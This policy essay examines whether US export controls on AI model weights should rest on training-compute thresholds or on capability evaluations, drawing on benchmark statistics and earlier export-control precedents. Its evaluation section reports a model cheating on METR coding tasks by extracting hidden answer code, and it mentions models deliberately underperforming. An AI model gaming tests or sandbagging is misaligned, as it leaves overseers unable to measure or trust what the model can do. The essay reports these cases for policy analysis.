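In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher might write out solutions to many problems, giving the student cleaner examples than ordinary web text does. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher while its own training stayed below the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

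4E091 added a closed-weight teacher's training compute to the student's count if the teacher's data made up more than 10% of the student's training, but the teacher's compute can be a very poor measure of what the student learned. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model with 10^22 operations, 15% of them on unpublished conversations written by a closed-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. The customer-service model's count is then just over 1.5 × 10^26, so its weights need a license, even if it can only handle refunds. If another company also used 10^22 operations, but 9% of them were on examples of cyberattacks written by the same teacher, its model's count would be only 10^22.

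Fine-tuning can also give a model a new specialty while barely raising its total training compute, and it does not require a teacher model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Researchers were arguing about most of these problems before BIS wrote its rule. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, criticized this approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), concluding that thresholds as governments had implemented them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

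She argued that the relationship between compute and performance was changing too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Better data, distillation and techniques applied after training were making small models more capable. She also thought researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, and that governments had given no clear justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. At the time, no deployed model had reached the American threshold.

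Some of her evidence was weaker than it looked. For example, she noted that Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of the parameters. But training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters takes as many operations to train as one with 176 billion if it processes 22 times as much data. Comparing models by parameters alone can exaggerate how much less compute the smaller one used.

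Hooker also wrote that techniques applied while a model is in use could improve its performance by 5 to 20 times. Heim and Koessler cited some of the same research but equated the gains with using 5 to 20 times more training compute. The difference matters because performance rises much more slowly than compute. Even on Heim and Koessler's reading, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that spans the American threshold.

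Hooker's suggested alternatives were a threshold that moved with the models released each year and an index that combined several measures. A moving threshold would limit the number of covered models, but it would cover the top models every year whether or not they were dangerous.

Heim and Koessler accepted that compute was a crude measure of risk, but thought Hooker had misunderstood what the thresholds were for. In their view, compute should only identify the models that deserve a closer look. Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, took much the same position and wanted a mechanism for updating the threshold. Heim co-wrote both replies, so they aren't independent.

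Heim and Koessler's defense doesn't easily apply to 4E091. They wrote that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less definitive requirements. A duty to notify the government or test a model fits that description. BIS, however, used its threshold to require a license and applied a presumption of denial to recipients in most of the world.

Later events have supported Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are weak. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and they expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, if at all. They also thought post-training was unlikely to let models "leapfrog" others that had used orders of magnitude more compute. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 saved about one order of magnitude in pre-training compute, so it is probably not quite a counterexample.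 But a leading developer released a better model with less training compute only about a year after the new techniques arrived.

Hooker's doubts about the importance of scale have held up less well. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over their study period, and that this growth could explain all of the improvement in the top score. But their main analysis excluded reasoning models, and when they included a few, progress at the frontier looked less dependent on scale.

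### Dangerous abilities

All these measurements concern general ability or mathematics, whereas BIS was worried about weapons and cyberattacks. No published study seems to compare dangerous abilities directly with training compute across a large set of models.

The gap between compute and capability is especially important for specialized biology models, such as those that predict protein structure. Heim and Koessler note that these tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. A threshold of 10^26 operations would miss almost all of them. Biden's executive order tried to cover them with a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, but Hooker saw no sign that models near or above it were decidedly riskier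 than earlier ones. Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of their training data.

A few studies of general-purpose models have examined how capability relates to risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' hazardous biological knowledge with how often they refused harmful requests. Among the models with the most such knowledge, several versions of Claude refused at least 90% of the time, while several versions of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, refused less than 40%.

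*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' general ability and how safely they behaved. In a simple linear regression, ability would explain about 1% of the variation in safety.

Despite these results, capability can still matter to an export control on weights, because a recipient who trains away a model's refusals may still have its hazardous knowledge. *FUSE* (2026) separates knowledge from defenses in tests of 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. Models with similar knowledge had very different defenses, and some of those defenses were filters on the developer's servers, which a recipient of the weights wouldn't get. In one case, the filters silently dropped 78.6% of requests.

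Compute could predict hazardous knowledge better than it predicts refusals, since models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training. This is a guess, because the studies compare these properties with one another or with general ability, not with compute.

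## From a test result to a licensing line

A capability trigger would measure a dangerous ability directly instead of inferring it from compute. To write one, BIS would have to name a harm and choose tasks to represent it. It would also have to decide how hard testers should try to bring out a model's ability, how they should run and score the test, what the pass mark should be, and when they must retest.

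Suppose BIS wanted to require a license for the weights of any model that can take over a small company's network by itself in at least half its attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has already built a suitable test, a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first scouting the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026.

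### The harm and the tasks

"Cyberattacks" is too broad a category to test. A model that can break into a small business may be no use against a bank or a power station. AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete the simulation in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure doesn't show that the model is bad at industrial attacks. A regulator who looked only at the score might have assumed that it did and cleared the model.

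The simulated networks are also easier targets than many real ones. They have no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but that these tests can't show whether it can attack well-defended ones. For BIS, the results are decent evidence of a risk to small businesses but much weaker evidence of a risk to defense contractors.

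Choosing which harm to focus on is hard partly because general-purpose models have so many uses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on the prompts and tools that users supply.

BIS could limit the trigger to one domain, such as network attacks, but it would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology. If it covered several domains, it would need a test and a pass mark for each, and every added test would raise the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. A single average score would avoid this buildup of false alarms but could hide a danger confined to one domain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that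 a system trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still do poorly on general benchmarks.

### Checking a test against the real world

A benchmark is useful to a regulator only if higher scores go with a higher risk of harm. In biology, the scores were already worrying by early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was much less clear whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work.

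*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether LLMs help novices with biology tasks. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

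The main measure of success was whether a participant grew cells, assembled DNA and produced a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut it by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

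The trial was this imprecise because almost everyone failed. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other measures were more favorable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and people with models generally completed more steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

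A computer-based test would have given a very different impression. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) discusses the trial alongside another study from the same month, in which novices with access to models were roughly four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. The laboratory trial may well have understated the danger, since 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for advice, and more capable models have come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

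One of the trial's organizers described its practical lessons in a piece for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. Finding people who could run it was a bigger obstacle than the money, since a leading biology benchmark had cost more. The organizer proposes to keep using quick benchmarks for each new model and run a trial about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean.

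The METR post is explicit that this plan works only if developers can correct a mistake later, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model they still host. Exported weights can't be recalled, so if BIS approved a model for export because of its benchmark score and a trial six months later showed that the score was misleading, the recipient would still have the model.

Regulators would have to convert even a clear laboratory result into a level of risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely if a future trial found a much larger effect, with models making novices five times as successful. This is informed opinion about rare events, but it suggests that a regulator shouldn't treat a fivefold gain in the laboratory as a fivefold increase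 in danger.

### The version of the model and the testers' effort

An export control on model weights should rest on a test of the model without the safeguards that a recipient could remove. Outside testers can run such a test if the developer cooperates. For instance, OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards (METR, 2026).

For a control on API access, it makes more sense to test the model with its safeguards. The result then depends on how hard the testers try to get around the safeguards, an issue that came up in the dispute over Fable 5. The result can also change after the test, since a developer could bring a model under the licensing line by improving its filters, and a user could push it back over by publishing a way around them.

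Testers can also get very different scores from the same model without changing its safeguards. The best-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation in which the player has to work out the rules. The games don't measure anything dangerous, but they show how much scores can depend on the "harness", the software that connects a model to a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. The same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old material instead.

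OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general-purpose settings fair if any customer could use them, but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. He conceded that scores could be harder to compare if each company used its own settings.

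His distinction makes sense for a benchmark meant to measure general intelligence, but less for an export control, since a foreign intelligence service would willingly build a harness for one particular kind of attack. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game with no harness and 97.1% with a specially built one. On another game, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the same harness.

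ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for OpenAI's next flagship model under two general-purpose setups. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarizes long records. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
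|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

If a license requirement applied at 50%, this model would need a license when tested on the Standard harness at high effort, but not at medium effort. With the Provider Adapter, it would need one at any setting.

An export control should ideally be based on what a skilled and well-funded recipient could get out of the weights, including by training them further. BIS can't observe that in advance. It could instead test every model with the same tools, prompts and token limit, which would make results comparable but would often understate what a model can do. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. A pass under fixed conditions is therefore good evidence that a model is over the licensing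 line, but a fail is weaker evidence that it is under.

### Running and scoring the test

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier one. Under the hypothetical 50% rule, only the newer checkpoint would need an export license.

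Ten attempts are too few to support this distinction. A model doesn't do the same thing every time, so its success rate in a test is only an estimate of its underlying rate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a proportion p of n attempts, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives about 31% to 83%. Both intervals include 50%, so neither version is clearly above or below the line. The two results aren't clearly different either, because two equally capable versions would show a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

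The newer version is probably better. AISI reports that it also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. But a regulator with only the results from The Last Ones couldn't be confident that the newer version was better. A compute threshold doesn't have this kind of error, because two people who apply the same counting rules to the same records should get the same number.

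A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

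METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

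If BIS required a license for models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be under the line by METR's usual method and over it by both of the others. The usual method may not be the right one for a trigger concerned with cyberattacks. Copying a hidden answer doesn't show that a model can do the task, but finding and exploiting a flaw in the testing software is a hacking skill.

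This was an unusually messy case, though METR's ranges are wide even in ordinary cases. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also looked at the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That approach seems sensible, and a licensing officer could do something similar, but it would be difficult to write into a control list entry that exporters have to apply themselves.

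### Where the pass mark goes

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds create sharp boundaries. A model that succeeds 51% of the time is hardly more dangerous than one that succeeds 49% of the time. Compute thresholds and speed limits have the same weakness. Capability tests also have random error, which can be larger than the differences between the models being sorted.

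With ten attempts and a pass mark of five, a model with a true success rate of 40% would wrongly require a license about 37% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would be wrongly cleared about 17% of the time. BIS could choose which mistake it would rather make. It could require a license only when the whole 95% interval is above 50%, which would take 9 or 10 successes, or require one unless the whole interval is below 50%, which would take only 2. With 2 to 8 successes, the interval includes 50%, so the result doesn't establish which side of the line the model is on. Both versions of Mythos Preview fall in that range.

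BIS would also have to choose whether to set the licensing line at a fixed level of ability or relative to other models. A fixed level stays tied to the harm, but as AI improves, more models will pass it, including foreign ones, and the control will do less and less good.

A licensing line based on comparison with the best current models would limit the number of models covered, much like the moving compute threshold that Hooker suggested, and would have the same weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Under such a definition, very few models qualify if progress slows, because they have to match a year-old record that is close to the current one, and many more qualify if progress speeds up. A developer's legal position would also depend on what its competitors released, and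 the comparison would include the measurement error in both models' scores.

For an export control, the most relevant comparison is probably between a model and what the recipient can already get. BIS took this approach in 2025 when it excluded from its controls closed-weight models that were no better than the best open-weight one. The danger a model adds is often called its "marginal risk", and Ziosi and colleagues list inconsistent baselines for measuring it among the field's unresolved problems. The biology trial compared people who had models with people who had only the internet. That comparison can show whether the models helped, but not whether a new closed-weight model would help more than the open-weight models already available.

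### Retesting and worn-out tests

The two Mythos Preview results came from versions of the same model about a month apart. AISI points out that a model's capabilities can jump without a new release. BIS could miss such a jump if it required a test only when a developer launched a new model, but requiring one for every saved version might force a developer to repeat the tests many times during a single training run.

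A model's measured ability can also rise when nobody has changed its weights. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games by changing two settings. A compute count changes only when a developer trains the model further, so it is clear when to check again. Under a capability trigger, a model could cross the licensing threshold after its weights had been legally exported, because someone else built a better harness for it.

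Tests can also become too easy. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In July, The Decoder reported a record of 30.2%, up from 7.8%, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On September 3, less than six months after the test's release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. By comparison, BIS took about 18 months to replace the diffusion rule after announcing that it would.

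ARC Prize had worked hard to make the test last. It kept most of the important games private and excluded public-game scores from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scored 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also scored models on how few actions they needed, because it expected them to remain inefficient even when they could solve the games. But ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

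Part of the increase may have come from developers preparing for the test. Opus 5 was the first record holder developed after the format became public, and on a private set of similar games called Witness, it improved on its predecessor by much less. The Decoder cautions that this doesn't prove Anthropic trained on the exact tasks. Still, developers would have a stronger reason to study a test that determined whether they needed a license. A secret test would be harder to prepare for, which is one advantage of the classified benchmark the US government is planning.

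Cyber tests are also becoming too easy. The longest of AISI's self-contained hacking tasks takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute keeps the limit low partly because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon. It is now building simulations with active defenses.

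BIS can still use a test to enforce a fixed line when the best models all score 100%. If the pass mark is 50%, those models are clearly over it. The test becomes useless when BIS wants to raise the line or judge whether one advanced model is more dangerous than another. BIS would probably want to do both fairly soon, because if nearly every new model crossed the line, it would receive many license applications for models with foreign equivalents.

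### More attempts, wider margins and more tests

Supporters of capability triggers can reply that much of this is ordinary measurement error, which regulators routinely handle. Testers can run more attempts, leave a margin around the pass mark, and combine several tests.

More attempts narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many. The table shows what the 95% Wilson intervals would have been if the two versions of Mythos Preview had kept the same success rates over longer tests.

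| Attempts | 30% success | 60% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 40 | 18% to 45% | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 50% to 69% |
| 1,000 | 27% to 33% | 57% to 63% |

One hundred attempts are enough to distinguish the two versions, and the better one just clears the 50% line. A model that succeeded 55% of the time would need about 384 attempts to clear it. Each attempt on The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens, so 100 attempts could use 10 billion. That is a lot of computation for one test, but the test can be automated. Laboratory trials are much harder to scale up. At the success rates in the biology trial, a new trial would need more than 600 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

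Testers can also get more information from each attempt. AISI recorded how far each model got as well as whether it finished. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps can distinguish between models that never finish, but regulators would have to judge how dangerous a model is if it completes only two-thirds of the steps in an attack.

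With a margin, BIS could exempt models that score well below the line, require licenses for those well above it, and ask for more testing in between. This would work well for many models. Even with only ten attempts, a model that never succeeds has a 95% interval for its success rate that ends at about 28%, well below 50%. The models left in the middle would need the most testing, and they would tend to be the ones close to the level that worried BIS.

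Combining tests helps when they fail for different reasons. The Cooling Tower result made it more believable that Mythos Preview had really improved. But neither network simulation has active defenders, so averaging the two results can't show how a model would do against a defended network. OpenAI could have run GPT-5.6 Sol a thousand times on the official ARC-AGI-3 harness and got a precise score of about 13%, even though the same weights could reach 38%. Repeating a test doesn't help either if a developer or a model deliberately holds back the model's performance.

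## Whether an exporter can know in advance that it needs a license

Even an accurate capability test could make a poor export control if developers couldn't find out in time whether their models needed a license. One legal objection to capability triggers is that what a model "can do" may be too indefinite to put on a control list. Governments have controlled other products by their performance for decades, with mixed results, and their experience is a good check on this objection.

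### Why exporters need a definite answer

A company that classifies its product wrongly can break the law without meaning to. Criminal liability under the two main export statutes usually requires a "willful" act, according to Williams Mullen's *Dealing With Violations In Export and Import Transactions* (2024), but civil liability does not. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. A penalty can be as high as twice the transaction's value.

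The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats knowingly making an illegal export as a separate violation from the export itself. In 2017 it charged Nordic Maritime with illegally re-exporting seismic survey equipment to Iran, and separately with doing so knowingly. The Commerce Department upheld the findings of liability and barred the company from US exports for 15 years, but sent a proposed $31.4 million penalty back for reexamination. A developer that honestly underestimated its model's capabilities would still be liable for exporting it without a required license, though not for doing so knowingly.

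An exporter in doubt can ask BIS to classify its product, and the regulations give BIS 14 days to answer. If the exporter applies for a license, the government is supposed to decide within 90 days, although some steps in the review don't count toward the limit. A machine tool builder can plan around a delay of that length, but it does more harm to an AI developer, whose model may be among the best for only a few months.

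The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, also recognizes the need for a definite answer. Its *Best Practice Documents* (2018) include criteria for choosing which dual-use items to control. Members should consider "the ability to make a clear and objective specification of the item", as well as whether countries outside the group can supply it, whether members can control its export effectively, and whether another international regime already covers it.

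This criterion is for Wassenaar members to weigh and doesn't bind a country that acts alone, as the United States did with 4E091. It matters more for a control that other countries are supposed to adopt. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, a rule in the Federal Register (2015), explains that members agree on changes by consensus each December and then write them into their own laws. If an entry is vague, around 40 governments can each read it differently. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identifies three assumptions behind international cooperation on export controls, which are that governments can define the controlled items, that they know whom to direct the controls against, and that they can control technology transfer at all.

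### When the answer becomes available

Suppose a export rule sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and a developer plans to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations over 90 days. At a constant rate, the model will pass the threshold on day 60. The developer therefore knows before training starts that it will need a license from that day to keep a copy of the weights in a foreign data center. Allowing 90 days for the review, it should apply 30 days before training starts.

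Under a capability trigger, this developer would have to guess whether it needed a license. It could extrapolate from its smaller models, but scores on particular tasks sometimes jump as models get larger, as GPT-3's did on arithmetic. It could also test saved versions of the model during the run. But if the day 50 version scored below the threshold and the day 60 version scored above it, the developer still wouldn't know whether the weights it copied abroad on day 55 had needed a license.

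How much this matters depends on the developer. A license requirement for exports doesn't stop a company from using its model at home, so a surprising test result wouldn't waste the whole training run. It would be much more disruptive for a company with servers in several countries, or with foreign researchers who work on the weights every day, since giving those researchers access can be a deemed export. These companies need to know during training whether they need a license.

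Exporters can more easily know in advance whether they need a license if the rule uses a compute threshold rather than a capability evaluation, but they still can't always be certain. Late reinforcement learning or a data supplier's undisclosed compute could make a developer's count under 4E091 wrong, though the developer would at least know what information was missing.

BIS could classify a model by the test results and tools available on the day of export, so that later improvements in tools would not change whether the exporter had needed a license. The recipient would still benefit from those improvements.

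### Performance limits already on the list

Many entries on the US control list already depend on what a product can do. *The Commerce Control List*, on the government's eCFR site, covers high-velocity guns "capable of accelerating projectiles to 1.5 km/s or greater". It also covers certain large vacuum pumps that move at least 15 cubic meters of gas a second and can produce a vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals.

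The pump entry requires the exporter to measure pumping speed with nitrogen or air, and the vacuum at the pump's input with the input blocked off. The entry for pressure transducers, which turn pressure measurements into a signal, defines accuracy to include nonlinearity, hysteresis and repeatability at ambient temperature. The gun entry gives no test method, presumably because engineers already agree on what a speed of 1.5 kilometers a second means. There is no such agreement on what it means for a model to be able to attack a network, so an AI entry would have to describe the test in much more detail.

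Machine tools are the most useful comparison, because their entry, 2B001, contains rules for imperfect measurements. It controls certain tools by "unidirectional positioning repeatability", which is roughly how closely a machine returns to the same position each time it approaches from the same direction. For a lathe axis less than a meter long, the limit is 0.9 micrometers, and a smaller number means a better machine.

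A builder can follow a standard procedure instead of testing every machine it sells. It measures each axis on five machines of the same model under the international standard ISO 230-2:2014, and the average becomes the model's "stated" value for that axis. Under the European version of the entry, in a text from the Council of the European Union, the builder of a model outside the control should have to reaffirm its accuracy every 18 months if any axis has a stated value within 0.7 micrometers of the limit. With a limit of 0.9 micrometers, the builder would have to recheck a model at 1.5 but not one at 1.7.

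The entry also instructs builders to disregard measurement uncertainty, so a builder with a stated value of 1.0 doesn't have to argue with an official about whether the true value might be 0.9.

The machine tool entry also shows that a trigger can work even if the exporter has to build the product before measuring it. But a lathe builder designs to a target precision and can predict the measurement fairly well, which is harder for an AI developer. An AI model can also become several times more capable when a customer finds a better way to prompt it, while a lathe's precision doesn't depend on the customer's instructions in this way.

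BIS could extend the rule on measurement uncertainty to AI by treating a model's observed success rate as its official one. The rule would work less well for AI because repeated tests can give very different results. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time, and a license is required if it succeeds in at least five of ten attempts. About 28% of the time, two competent testers would disagree on whether it needs a license.

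### Supercomputers and the rising limit

Governments based export thresholds for supercomputers on a measure that manufacturers could calculate without running the machine. From 1991 to 2006, the United States used "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It then switched to "adjusted peak performance" (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second.

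Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) lists what a rating system for controlling computers needs. It must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and able to produce a single number for each computer. The APP formula is

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

where R is a processor's peak rate for calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which perform the same calculation on a whole array of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors.

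One of the guide's examples is a processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and produces two results per cycle, for a peak rate of 0.0052 teraflops. Its APP is 0.3 × 0.0052, or 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors has an APP of about 1.6 WT, more than twice the 2006 limit of 0.75. But if a company links any number of ordinary four-processor servers through a standard Ethernet network, the APP stays at 0.00624 WT, the figure for one server. Anyone can apply this rule, but it allows a large cluster to be rated as a small computer.

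The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons for the exception. The new limit took account of Chinese clusters of ordinary computers that were already among the fastest machines in the world, and the government wanted to concentrate on specialized systems that it could still control. The weight of 0.3 was a rough estimate of how other systems performed relative to vector machines. The government used benchmarks from the Departments of Defense and Energy to help set the limit, but exporters didn't have to run any performance tests themselves.

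Training compute meets the guide's requirements fairly well, apart from complications such as generated data, but AI evaluations meet them much less well. Evaluations can produce a single number, and an official can inspect the records, but the result depends heavily on software. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, for example, varied with the harness used.

The guide also discusses computers whose owners can pay to unlock extra speed. The exporter rates the computer as shipped and recalculates if the speed later increases. The guide assumes that only the manufacturer or its agent can unlock the extra speed. That assumption fails for model weights, because the recipient can get more capability from them without the developer's help. Chips that users can reconfigure after purchase may be a closer comparison. The guide says the rating for these chips is likely to be based on the manufacturer's own experience,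 and calculating it may require private company information.

A definite limit can still become obsolete quickly. The table, based on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), shows how the MTOPS limit changed. The first two figures are the general licensing level. The later ones are the limits for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India, at first for civilian customers and eventually for all customers.

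| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The government raised the limit seven times in ten years, by a factor of almost 1,000 in total, or about one doubling a year. If it had kept the 1992 limit, exporters would have needed a license for ordinary desktop computers by 2004, when most new ones ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Congress slowed the changes by requiring the president to justify each new limit in a report and then wait before it took effect.

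Calling MTOPS an objective number also obscured how much judgment went into setting the threshold. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe GAO's finding that officials raised the threshold based on how widely available computers were, without clearly explaining which military uses they were trying to prevent. Neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable". An exporter knew whether it needed a license, but it was less clear what the requirement achieved.

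The unit itself eventually became unreliable. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it overstated the performance of systems built from ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers. The calculation sometimes required private details of a computer's design, and "even then experts had difficulty agreeing on the correct value". A license requirement based on a calculated number can therefore also become unclear when the technology changes. As developers relied more on generated data, the rules for counting it in 4E091 might well have had the same problem.

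By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies had recommended abandoning MTOPS. Its defenders replied that an imperfect common standard was better than none. The government kept the basic approach but changed the formula. BIS later raised the new limit, following a Wassenaar decision in December 2009. The new formula, APP, is still in use. The processor maker AMD (2026) publishes APP figures for its products in a document of export compliance metrics, so a server company can look them up. A company that adapts another developer's AI model has no comparable number to look up.

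### Encryption and the technical review

Export controls on encryption first used an even simpler trigger, the length of the secret key. In the 1990s, the US government generally made products with short keys much easier to export than products with long ones. An exporter can read the key length from its product's design. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the number of keys an attacker may have to try by 2^16, or 65,536.

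Key length was a clear specification, but the danger posed by a given length kept changing. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in less than three days. Companies abroad were also selling products with longer keys. In January 2000 the United States began to allow exports of most commercial encryption products with keys of any length, after a one-time technical review of each product.

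Key length still helps determine which products the encryption entry covers, and the usual threshold for ordinary symmetric encryption is 56 bits. For some of the more sensitive products, the exporter submits technical information to BIS and can generally start selling to most non-government customers after 30 days, unless BIS puts the request on hold. The exporter needs to know that it must make a submission and when it may ship, but it doesn't need to predict how officials will assess the product.

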